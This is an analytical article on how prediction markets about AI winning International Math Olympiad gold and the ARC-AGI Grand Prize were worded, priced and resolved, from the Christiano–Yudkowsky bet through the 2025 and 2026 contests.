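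He also barred companies from making many separate attempts and reporting only one that won gold. If each of a hundred attempts had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. A single system could still generate many candidate proofs and choose among them by an automatic rule, as long as it submitted one proof per problem and did everything within the time limit. He allowed a hundred different companies to make one attempt each, which in principle has the same statistical flaw. That makes sense for a bet on whether any AI can win gold, but one success needn't imply a reliable system.

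A system counted as "built before the IMO" only if, by then, its software had been written, its computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. Outsiders can't easily check when the settings were chosen. Christiano promised to give any attempt made within a week of the contest the benefit of the doubt, unless there were clear signs that the system had been adjusted after a failed attempt. He said he would grow more suspicious the longer a company waited.

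Grading left more room for judgment. Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and would accept their verdict if it looked defensible to him. He didn't want to argue over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7. If a company had no defensible claim to gold and the grading was very uncertain, he would settle the bet at his own estimate of the probability that the proofs would have earned full marks.

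He also conceded that Yudkowsky might claim victory if a company solved the 2025 problems late in the year, and his long clarification did not settle the question. "I don't love it but it's not crazy," he wrote on Manifold, adding that the market would probably resolve YES in that case. He would have given that version of the bet a probability of about 10%, compared with 8% for his own.

### The results of July 2025

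On 19 July, three days after the second exam, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced in a thread, reposted by Willison, that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and earned 35 of 42 points, exactly the score needed for gold. This made the late deadline irrelevant. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had earned the same score on the same five problems.

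| Christiano's condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Enough full solutions for gold | Five, with no points to spare | Five, with no points to spare |
| 4.5 hours for each day | Met, by the company's account | Met, by the company's account |
| Defensible grading | Three former IMO medalists, in unanimous agreement | The olympiad's own coordinators |
| Attempt within a week | Announced after 3 days | Announced after 5 days |

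OpenAI's result was more open to challenge over grading. A single lost point would have put it below gold, and the graders who found that it had lost none were chosen by OpenAI. But OpenAI published the proofs, and critics complained about their clipped, half-grammatical style without finding an error that would have put it below gold. Christiano had said that he would accept such grading. In any case, the bet needed only one success, and the official verdict on DeepMind's proofs provided it.

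Repeated attempts are harder for outsiders to rule out. Both models were allowed only one submission, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Deep Think explores several lines of thought at once and combines them before answering, which Christiano's terms permit. Google also gave the model good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on olympiad mathematics. This would break the terms only if someone had written the tips after seeing the 2025 problems, and nothing public suggests that. OpenAI's model produced no solution to problem 6, and Wei said it "knew" it didn't have one. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a core team of three researchers and a final two-month sprint.

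After the contest, a trader on Manifold reviewed other entrants that fell short of the market's conditions. Harmonic, a company whose system writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems but needed more than 4.5 hours for some of them. ByteDance reported a silver-level score after about three days of work. Huawei's system reportedly scored 34, one point short of gold.

The mathematician Terence Tao objected to comparing any such scores with those of students. He asked readers to imagine a national team whose leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them use textbooks and software, has all six work together, or steers them away from dead ends. The leader might also submit only the best of six solutions, or withdraw quietly if none was good enough. Students who might not reliably earn bronze under normal conditions could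 then reliably earn gold. Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results whose methods the company hadn't disclosed in advance, and that his remarks weren't about any single result.

Christiano's conditions rule out some of these changes, including extra days and helpful rewording, but he deliberately allowed others. He allowed unlimited computing within 4.5 hours, which resembles one of Tao's examples, in which the leader puts the students in a machine that gives them months of thinking time while hours pass outside. A company that failed could also withdraw quietly, since it had no duty to announce the result. Tao's objections are strong against the claim that an AI performed like a gold medalist, or that one company's model is better than another's. They matter little to the bet, which was about whether an AI could produce the proofs in time.

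### How the market resolved

Manifold's price reached 93% after OpenAI's announcement. At that point, a commenter under Christiano's 2022 post thought the result didn't yet meet the standards of the bet but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. A later reply, undated but written between 19 July and 14 November 2025, reported that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". Christiano had been the more skeptical of the two, so his confirmation was the strongest available, and traders never found out what Chen would have done if Yudkowsky alone had claimed success.

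Some copies of the market page show a different outcome, "resolved Dec 9" and N/A. This label belongs to the sweepstakes version, which offered cash prizes. A Manifold banner on one copy identifies it as a sweepstakes market. The label was already on the page in January 2025, so that version was cancelled in December 2024, seven months before the contest rather than after it. The two versions shared a comment thread, which is why remarks from 2025 appear beneath a market that had already ended.

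When a trader asked why the cash version had closed, the answer on Manifold was that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market and that it had been "sweepified in haste". The mana version continued under the same criteria for at least seven more months.

### Whether the price was too low

Mikhail Samin, who in 2023 had put the chance of an AI gold by 2027 above 70%, said after the results that the olympiad markets had been "incredibly underpriced", especially in the past year. *i bet usd500 on ai winning the imo gold medal by 2026* describes another early bet, of $500 at even odds in 2023. Forecasts elsewhere had also predicted dates that were too late. According to a tally that circulated after the contest, the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024.

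Samin's charge fits Chen's market much better on some dates than on others. For much of the year before the contest, the price was between about 69% and 85%. At 85%, the Brier score is 0.02, and a YES buyer could gain at most 18%. In mid-July the price was 45%, which gives a Brier score of 0.30, and a YES buyer at that price more than doubled their mana. So if the market was badly wrong in its last year, it was in the final months, when traders who had been right changed their minds.

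Epoch AI's analysis of the problems is a partial defense of those traders. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with pages of algebra in place of one insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the standard human route |
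| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the standard human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the standard human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

The 2025 olympiad had one hard problem instead of the usual two. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these five, including one rated 30 by Deep Think in May and one rated 40 by AlphaProof in 2024. Epoch AI therefore saw little sign of new mathematical ability in the gold medals, but it was impressed by the reliability of five proofs without a logical gap, each from a single submission. No public model had reached gold. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 and earned partial credit on two others when graders took the best of four tries, and Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025)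 resolved NO.

A system's chance of gold depends partly on which problems are set, and this matters for judging the price. A system that reliably solved the easy and medium problems but no others would solve four in a normal year, which was enough for gold in about 30% of recent contests. An unusually easy set like that of 2025 comes up perhaps 8% of the time. Together these give the system a somewhat under 40% chance of gold, and the chance would be higher if it could also solve a hard problem. By this rough calculation, 45% looks like a reasonable price for anyone who thought AI was at about that level.

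The same finding can also be used to criticize the traders. If existing systems could solve the five problems, people who followed the field could have known that gold needed only a reasonably favorable set of problems and a company willing to try. Epoch AI's own estimate for AlphaProof was 70%, well above the traders' estimates. But Epoch AI also underestimated language models, giving only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or show real creativity. Traders could hardly have priced in OpenAI's method when most of the company's staff didn't know it would work. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the result had surprised many people there because the techniques were so new.

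The July price was probably too low, though by less than the outcome suggests. "Incredibly underpriced" better describes the forecasts from 2021 and 2022, including Christiano's and Yudkowsky's.

### Christiano's explanation of his error

Christiano gave his own account before the contest, in the same clarification on Manifold. His first reaction in 2021 had been that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away" and that 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after reading some problems and checking the scores needed for medals. Because AI had not improved in that time, he attributed this part of the mistake to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, rather than to a failure of AI forecasting. Yudkowsky had also picked the prediction he most disagreed with, which made Christiano's number more likely to be a bad estimate.

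He thought the final 8% was still too low, partly because of that same bias and partly because he wanted to stay consistent with his earlier statements. But he put more weight on the speed of public progress in AI mathematics over the four years, which he placed near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That is roughly what one would see if the 8% had been sound, since an 8% event should require unusually fast progress. However, the percentile is his own uncheckable estimate, made years later, of what he had expected.

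He had worried most that a traditional theorem prover would win gold by solving the mechanical problems in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. DeepMind's 2024 result closely matched that scenario but missed gold by one point. The 2025 golds went instead to language models that wrote their solutions in ordinary prose, in a year when gold required 35 points.

His other forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, was more accurate. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and neither model solved it. AlphaProof did solve problem 6 in 2024, but under the definition he had written two years earlier, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. With the qualifying contests over, the 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.002, compared with 0.85 for his 8% forecast of gold.

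## Stricter markets on the 2025 olympiad

Chen's market resolved YES because Christiano conceded. Other Manifold users wrote questions about the same contest with different conditions, none of which depended on Christiano or Yudkowsky. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each earned 35 points with a model that the public couldn't use, which met the conditions of some of these markets but not others. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a question with nearly the same headline as Chen's ended with YES shares almost worthless.

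### The one-month deadline

The largest of these markets was *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which the user jack opened shortly after DeepMind's silver-level result in July 2024. An AI had to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access and without seeing the problems beforehand. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August 2025, a month after the contest's official end. As under Christiano's conditions, the AI could use unlimited computing power and write in ordinary language or in Lean. jack advertised the market as similar to Chen's, with "better, clearer resolution criteria" and an earlier deadline.

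Unlike Christiano, jack didn't require a company to finish its AI before the contest. Most companies keep their models closed, so outsiders can't check when a system was ready. A short deadline at least leaves less time for the published solutions to get into the training data. One trader objected that a company could still adjust its system after reading the problems, or try many versions of AlphaProof until one succeeded by chance.

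That trader had in mind systems that are correct 5% to 50% of the time. If a system solves each problem half the time, one attempt has only a 3% chance of solving all five problems, but ten versions would almost certainly solve all five between them. jack replied that such a collection would itself be an AI system and would count if it kept to the time limit and nobody chose the versions after seeing the questions. jack wanted rules under which a result like DeepMind's silver would have counted if it had met the time limit, and knew of no stricter check that would have allowed this.

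The price was 65% in a copy of the page from September 2024, when only 36 people had traded. It reached 77% by the end of January 2025, according to Manifold. In about April it was still 69%, even though traders had already discussed the poor USAMO scores. It then fell to 51% in a copy from 24 May, 44% in one from 1 July and 38% in one from 9 July, six days before the first exam. By then 318 people had bet about Ṁ280,000. Most of the fall came after the USAMO news, as in Chen's market.

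The best argument for NO, made by one trader on Manifold, was that companies mostly trained reasoning models on problems with short answers, so the models learned shortcuts that don't work in proofs. This would explain how a model could do well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems where only the final answer counts, and still fail the USAMO. Another trader pointed out that Gemini 2.5 had scored about 25% on the USAMO. A skeptic replied that the test took place on 2 April, two weeks after the exam, and hinted that the model might have seen the solutions. The skeptics were right about the obstacle, since Noam Brown later said that OpenAI's new techniques make models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as olympiad proofs.

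Other reasons for selling were weaker. One trader bought Ṁ500 of NO because they took an interview with Terence Tao to imply that AI couldn't solve the problems in 4.5 hours, and they suspected that Tao had inside information. Another guessed that people proposing problems would first try them on a language model and rewrite any that it could solve. jack saw no reason for them to do this, since contestants can't use models. Five of the six problems turned out to be unusually manageable for AI.

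If the market resolved YES, its Brier score would be 0.38 at a price of 38%, compared with 0.05 at 77%. After the price reached 38%, a Manifold trader offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 40%. If other traders filled the whole order, the buyer would get 25,000 shares and make a profit of Ṁ15,000 on a YES resolution.

Chen's market was at 45% about three days after jack's was at 38%. If the two prices are comparable, about a sixth of the chance of YES in Chen's market came from cases that jack's rules excluded, such as an announcement in the autumn. The estimate is rough because jack's rules were looser about when a company had to finish its system.

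Both companies announced their results about a month before jack's deadline. OpenAI also said that its model had "no tools or internet", in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The stored copies of jack's page predate its resolution, but if the companies' accounts are accurate, the market clearly should have resolved YES under its written rules. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for the conditions of its test, including the time limit and the lack of internet access. The olympiad's coordinators confirmed Google's score, but Google disclosed little about how its model had achieved it.

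A market with a one-week limit would have resolved NO despite two gold-level results if Google and OpenAI had both waited until 28 July to announce them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the companies that cooperated with the olympiad agreed on 16 July to wait at least that long before announcing anything. Google later got permission to announce earlier, and OpenAI wasn't part of the agreement.

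Traders had this argument again over Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad*, a market on the 2026 contest. One trader wanted it to close a week after the exams because a longer wait would allow contamination and human help. He or she added that companies had announced their 2025 results within three to five days. The creator refused, saying that grading takes time and that the olympiad asks companies not to upstage the students. The trader called these concerns "demonstrably false in 2025", but Harmonic had scheduled its announcement for 28 July, 12 days after the second exam. The market stayed at 60% to 70% for about a year. By 23 July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Наздогнав людей* (2026).

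Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025* used jack's rules but set a higher bar, requiring an AI to match the top human score. Five students got full marks, so the two AIs with gold-medal scores fell seven points short. The price was 11% in a copy of the page from 22 July, when Harmonic and others had not yet reported their results.

### A model the public could already use

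Lovre, another Manifold user, asked whether an AI that was publicly accessible before the contest would win gold. To qualify, the model had to be publicly known, and there had to be credible evidence that people outside the company had run it and produced the solutions. Lovre would have accepted even a model that only outside safety testers could use, as with OpenAI's o3-mini in January 2025, but not a purely internal system like AlphaProof. Lovre set this condition to limit how much information about the problems could reach the AI.

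One Manifold trader sold Ṁ302 of YES after imagining how this market could resolve NO even if a company won gold. The company would train a system good enough for gold, then spend a few months preparing it for release, so the public would get it only after the contest. OpenAI described almost exactly this plan in July, when it said it wouldn't release a model with that level of math ability for several months.

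Lovre had planned to follow Chen's market where possible, but resolved this one NO on 29 July based on scores from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model at the time, had earned 31.6%, or about 13 of the 42 points, which Lovre considered a clear NO. A trader then asked about a new paper in which researchers reported solving five of the six problems with the same model.

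### The scaffold around Gemini 2.5 Pro

The researchers had built a scaffold, meaning code and prompts that sample, check or select a model's answers. Theirs has the model draft a proof, check it for errors and revise it over several rounds. The current version of *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports five solved problems each with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. It reports an accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 points, one more than gold required. With a simpler method of choosing among attempts, the three models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1%.

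The first version included small hints for problems 1 and 2. It was also less automatic than the current version's title suggests. Mowshowitz quotes the researchers as saying that someone without mathematical training would have trouble getting the same score, and that they had spent time checking the solutions carefully. They also said that their prompts were very general and promised to release an automatic agent soon.

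Lovre rejected the result because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Once solutions are public, people who know them can steer a model toward the right approach, perhaps without meaning to. Lovre joked that putting the solutions in the prompt and asking the model to repeat them was certain to solve all six problems. The trader had also suggested waiting to see whether people found better ways to prompt the older models. Lovre doubted that any strategy devised without knowledge of the solutions could close such a large gap.

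The trader has a better case under the wording of Lovre's rules than this reply suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was public before the contest, and people outside Google had used it to produce the solutions. But the hints defeat the purpose Lovre had stated months earlier. They also affect the score, because without problems 1 and 2 the scaffold has three full solutions, worth 21 points.

The current version of the paper weakens Lovre's doubt somewhat, since a method that works with three companies' models probably doesn't just give them the answers in a hidden form. It can't remove the doubt, because the researchers were still working on problems whose solutions were public. Lovre proposed a better test using the same prompting strategy and the same models on the 2026 olympiad. If they earned gold or nearly gold there too, Lovre promised to admit the error and pay every YES bettor twice what they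 would have won. The perfect scores of July 2026 don't meet this condition if they came from newer models.

The same paper caused a dispute in RichBran's Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. A model counted as published if, before the contest, the public could use it or a paper described it in detail, so even a closed system could qualify. The model had to solve the problems within the normal time limits "or demonstrate equivalent performance" after their release. Someone had to claim the result by 1 September, and RichBran would extend the market if verification was still under way.

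These rules left room for a test after the contest but didn't mention scaffolds. One trader asked how much scaffolding was allowed. Another, who admitted a stake in the outcome, argued that the paper shouldn't count because of the hints and because it didn't seem to mention time limits. This trader thought the scaffold should disqualify the result even without hints, unless the researchers had announced it before the contest. A third trader at first mistook the paper for Google's official gold medal, then leaned toward excluding it but wasn't sure.

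The last objection is the hardest to settle from the text. If "an AI model" means Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model existed in time and someone found a better way to use it in July. If it means everything that produced the proofs, an essential part didn't exist yet when the contest began. The first reading has some basis, because people use models through prompts and software, but it would let a creator credit an old model with whatever its users later add. GPT-5 couldn't qualify on either reading, because OpenAI hadn't released it before the contest.

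RichBran had not ruled in the thread by mid-August. According to Manifold, the price was 12% on 9 July, when only nine people had bet a total of Ṁ391, and 6% in a copy from 16 August. Traders evidently expected NO. Because of the hints, NO was the better answer for the paper's first version, regardless of RichBran's view on scaffolds.

### One answer among eight

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered eight school competitions, from mathematics to earth science, and required only a gold by the end of 2025. Its creator, AlanTuring, was new to Manifold and didn't know whether an AI gold in informatics meant resolving all eight answers at once. A trader who had just bought Ṁ400 of YES explained that each answer could resolve separately, unlike in a similar type of Manifold market where the creator must resolve all the answers together. By 22 July the mathematics and informatics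 answers had resolved YES, and the other six were still open.

Mathematics was easy to settle, since a trader had posted a link to Google's announcement and the rules set no further conditions. For informatics, the evidence in the thread was a paper reporting that OpenAI's o3 had achieved gold at the 2024 contest. jack's rules explicitly excluded results on earlier olympiads, and Christiano had rejected a proposal to test o3 on the 2024 mathematics problems. But AlanTuring's rules required a gold "before the end of 2025" without naming a contest year, so a test on old problems could count.

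The remaining answers rested on a factual mistake. A trader asked how an AI could take the laboratory exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and AlanTuring replied that those contests were held only on paper. Another trader pointed out that the physics olympiad gives 30 points for theory and 20 for experiments. An AI with no experimental score could therefore earn at most 60%, which the trader thought made gold practically impossible. According to a note in the market's description, AlanTuring would still resolve these answers on the assumption that the contests were paper-only. Physics was trading at 40%, a price that reflected both forecasts about AI and guesses about whether AlanTuring would stand by the mistake.

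### Real money and named sources

Under the first part of Polymarket's rule, the market would resolve YES if "any AI" got a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of 2025. The rule then named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), and the market would also resolve YES if either one showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025* lists about $1 million in trading. According to Struct, a site that shows Polymarket trades, the last buyers of YES paid 0.1 cents for a share that would have paid a dollar.

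OpenAI's and Google's results couldn't satisfy either source. The Grand Challenge required developers to publish their AI before the first day of the contest, the demand Yudkowsky had called foolish. The AIMO Grand Prize is $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold level, according to Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won*, and the trading firm XTX Markets decides who has won it. YES last traded at 0.1 cents on Polymarket, so users there were almost certain of NO. Someone who had read only the first sentence of the rule could reasonably have bought YES on 19 July and lost nearly all of the stake.

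Kalshi, another real-money exchange, had a similar question, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*. It relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets to verify the outcome. YES cost 30 cents on Kalshi in about April 2025, when jack's market was at 69%. A Manifold trader took the gap as a sign that play-money traders were too confident about AI. Another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI.

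The second trader was essentially right, and both prices could have been reasonable. If the chance of an AI gold was 69%, a price of 30% for Kalshi's question implies a 43% chance that the winner would also satisfy the named sources. That seems high, since the leading candidates were closed systems, though traders may have hoped the sources would recognize a closed model anyway. The gap is weak evidence on whether play-money or real-money markets forecast better, because the two groups were betting on different events.

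Polymarket kept the same two sources for its question about 2026. YES traded at 82 cents in June 2026, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. At that price, traders either expected a publicly shared model to win or had overlooked the public-sharing requirement, the part of the rule that mattered most in 2025.

The prices below are the last known ones from before OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025.

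| Market | Main rule | Price before the result | Resolution | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | Gold under human time limits | 38% | YES on the written rules | Report due by 20 August |
| Lovre | Gold by a model outsiders could use before the contest | — | NO | Public access beforehand |
| RichBran | Gold by a model published before the contest | 12% | No ruling by mid-August; price then 6% | Publication beforehand, with scaffolds left undefined |
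| AlanTuring, mathematics answer | Any AI gold by the end of 2025 | — | YES | No condition beyond gold |
| Polymarket | AI gold confirmed by a named source | — | NO, judging by final trades at 0.1 cents | Both sources required a public model |

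## The ARC-AGI Grand Prize markets

Polymarket didn't count an AI gold medal at the olympiad because the winning models weren't public. A similar condition decided several Manifold markets on ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which a solver infers a puzzle's rule from a few examples. The yearly ARC Prize contest offers a Grand Prize linked to a score of 85%, but only to people who publish their code. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, but the prize stayed unclaimed for almost two more years.

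### The puzzles and the prize

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, followed by a new grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the new grid. In this small invented example, each digit stands for a color and 0 is blank.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
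| Input, top row | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 7 |
| Input, middle row | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 5 0 |
| Input, bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Output, top row | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | ? |
| Output, middle row | 0 2 0 | 4 0 0 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 0 2 0 | 4 0 0 | ? |

Example 1 fits at least two rules because a colored square might fill its whole column or only extend downward. In example 2, the square above the 4 stays blank, so colors must extend only downward. The answer is therefore 0 0 7, then 0 5 7, then 0 5 7. Real puzzles usually have larger grids and less obvious rules. Contestants may submit two answers for each test grid and get credit only if one is correct in every square, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

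Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize on 11 June 2024. They offered a Grand Prize of $600,000 to the first team to score 85% on a private set of puzzles. Contestants submit programs to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, which runs them on limited hardware without an internet connection. The lack of a connection excludes models like ChatGPT's, which run only on their owners' computers. Winners must publish their code.

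The 85% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The organizers said it was high enough to treat the test as solved but low enough to allow for the test's imperfections. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects the threshold to a figure of 84% from a New York University study of human solvers, though she isn't sure why the organizers chose 85%. She also dislikes the name ARC-AGI, because she doubts that solving these puzzles is the way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI).

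ARC Prize's *Day 1 Update*, from June 2024, promised that if a company beat the test in private, the contest would continue until someone openly reproduced the result. According to Mitchell, a widely read thread claimed a week after the launch that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had scored 51% using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An entry built on that model couldn't have won a prize, because GPT-4o is closed.

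The 2024 contest used the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The organizers released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format but are more complex and harder to generalize from, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A private set of 120 puzzles decides the final ranking, and another 120 "semi-private" puzzles are used for the scores shown during the contest. The semi-private puzzles could leak because the organizers have sent them to commercial models.

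ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*. It consists of games in which an AI must explore and work out for itself what to do. ARC Prize (2026) describes them as easy and even fun for people. The Manifold markets below concern the two older versions, but its arrival affected how traders read the rules.

### Jacob Pfau's markets

The Manifold user Jacob Pfau created a market on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize in 2024, then another on whether anyone would claim it by the end of 2025. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the 2024 contest drew 1,430 teams and raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, didn't publish its code, so first place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. In 2025, ARC Prize began requiring teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

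Nobody claimed the Grand Prize in 2024, so Pfau's first market should have resolved NO. The related questions listed on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* include a market on whether the prize would be claimed in 2024, probably Pfau's, at 4%. With a NO resolution, that price would give a Brier score of 0.002.

The market on 2025 was much less settled. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* attracted 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 in bets. Pfau apparently first wrote "by 2025", since a trader asked what would happen if someone won in 2024 and was told that Pfau was correcting the wording. Chen had to make almost the same correction to his olympiad market.

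Early support for YES was based partly on enthusiasm. When one trader asked why anyone expected a score of 85% when the best so far was 30%, another admitted that the forecast was mostly "vibes based". The second trader explained that the puzzles seemed easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating the test would bring status. Someone placed a limit order to buy Ṁ50,000 of YES at up to 75%.

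Better evidence came in November 2024, when a trader posted a paper on test-time training and bought Ṁ50 of YES. In this method, a model adjusts its parameters while working on a new puzzle. The paper reported a score of 53% on public puzzles with a fairly small model, and 61.9%, equal to the average human score, when the method was combined with one that writes programs. Public puzzles are a weaker test than private ones, but the method was relevant to the prize because it could run on a contestant's own hardware.

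By 16 December the price was 49%, which was reasonable based on the contest's record alone. The best private score had risen by more than 22 points in five months, and a winner would need another 30 in about a year.

### Why o3 did not raise the price

Four days later OpenAI announced o3's results. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% when it used far more computing power. The higher score beat the headline threshold, but o3 failed nearly every other condition. It was a closed model with no public code, and the test took place outside Kaggle on the semi-private set.

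A list of related markets on Manifold shows Pfau's question at 29% in a copy from 12 March 2025, 20 points lower than before o3, though the price may have risen briefly after the announcement. The fall might surprise a reader who had seen only the market's title and the 87.5%. A later copy of Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* shows Pfau's question at 7%.

The most likely reason is that traders expected the organizers to replace the puzzles. By mid-December, one trader had already complained in the market's comments that a switch to a harder set would be "really unfair" to people who had put a lot of work into their solutions. o3 made a switch more likely, because a nearly solved test was less useful for measuring progress. Its result could therefore make the prize harder to claim, even while making the feat look easier.

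Suppose that after seeing o3's results, traders believed an open system had an 80% chance of scoring 85% on the original puzzles during 2025. A price of 29% would then imply a 36% chance that the market would resolve YES if that happened, since 0.80 × 0.36 is about 0.29. The 80% is a guess, but the example shows how the price could fall while confidence in AI rose.

### A fixed bar and a moving contest

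Pfau had tried to protect traders from a rule change. He wrote in the description that if Chollet and his colleagues changed the Grand Prize requirements in 2025, the question would stay the same and the bar would remain at 85%. This covered a change in the threshold, but the organizers kept the threshold at 85% and changed the puzzles instead.

It was unclear whether Pfau had promised to keep only the 85% threshold, which would have let the market follow the contest to ARC-AGI-2, or to keep ARC-AGI-1 as the test too. By 12 March 2025, twelve days before the release of ARC-AGI-2, the market's title included "(v1, 2024 dataset)", which meant that a winner still needed 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Traders therefore knew which test counted before anyone had competed on ARC-AGI-2.

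Under the new title, the market still depended on whether someone claimed the Grand Prize, but from late March the organizers were offering that prize for ARC-AGI-2. A team that scored 90% on the original private puzzles would have met Pfau's bar but had no prize to claim. YES holders could have argued that the score was enough because the description defined success as a score, while NO holders could have pointed to the word "claimed". A promise to resolve YES for 85% on the original private set, whether or not the organizers still offered a prize for it, would have avoided the argument.

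Pfau never had to choose between these positions, because the market should have resolved NO under any of them. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest was 24%. On ARC-AGI-1, open systems were still far from 85%. Among the papers that won awards in 2025, a self-improving program called SOAR reached 52%. o3's scores did not count because they came from the wrong set of puzzles. A NO resolution gives Brier scores of 0.24 at the December price of 49%, 0.08 at 29% and 0.005 at 7%.

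Traders who wanted to bet on ability alone could use Greenblatt's market, which was about scores and allowed closed models.

### The contest in 2025

A second Manifold market, on whether the prize would be claimed before January 2026, followed the organizers' changes by accepting a winning score on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. Its description mentions the launch on 24 March 2025, but the market was already trading at 12% on 12 March, so someone must have updated the text later. Pfau's market was at 29% that day. Traders evidently thought the original puzzles offered a better chance, even though the organizers were about to retire them from the contest.

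*Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* was priced at 8% in a copy of the Manifold page from September 2025 and 9% in one from November. Assuming the November price was current, a NO share cost Ṁ0.91 and would pay Ṁ1 within two months if the prize went unclaimed, a return of about 10%. Inattention is a better explanation for this than the need to lock up mana, which shouldn't require such a high return over so short a time. Both copies show the same 78 traders and Ṁ47,000 in total bets.

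The results came out on 5 December. According to ARC Prize (2025), 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries. The winner, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03% and spent about 20 cents on each puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. The puzzles were harder than a year earlier, when the winning score was 53.5%, so the 2024 and 2025 scores can't be compared to show whether AI had improved.

Commercial models did better but also fell short of 85%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Poetiq, a company using a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. The contest's computing limit was worth roughly $50 for a set of 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each, so Poetiq's system cost about 70 times the limit, even apart from the question of closed models.

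ARC Prize concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to accuracy on puzzles of this kind, while efficiency still required new scientific ideas. It also suspected that models were benefiting from familiarity with the test. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colors in its reasoning although the prompt had given it only numbers and hadn't mentioned the test. Familiarity with public puzzles can help with private ones if the two sets are similar enough. Both observations favored a YES bet on the 2026 contest.

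### The market on a claim before 2027

The next market in the series was on whether the Grand Prize would be claimed before January 2027. It was small, with 83 traders and Ṁ19,000 in bets by spring 2026, and its price never stayed far from 50% for long.

| Copy of the Manifold page | Price of YES |
|---|---|
| Some time in 2025 | 35% |
| December 2025 | 55% |
| February 2026 | 46% |
| About April 2026 | 45% |

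When the price was 35%, another Manifold market implied a higher probability for the same event. Traders there bet on the year before which someone would claim the prize, and they gave "2027" a 46% chance. Since 2024 was already over, that answer covered any claim in 2025 or 2026. A trader could have bet against "2027" for about Ṁ0.54 a share and bought YES in the yes-or-no market for Ṁ0.35. The pair cost Ṁ0.89 and would pay Ṁ1 whatever happened, as long as the two markets' creators agreed about the outcome. But the market on years had only about Ṁ100 of liquidity, so any sizable bet would have closed the price gap.

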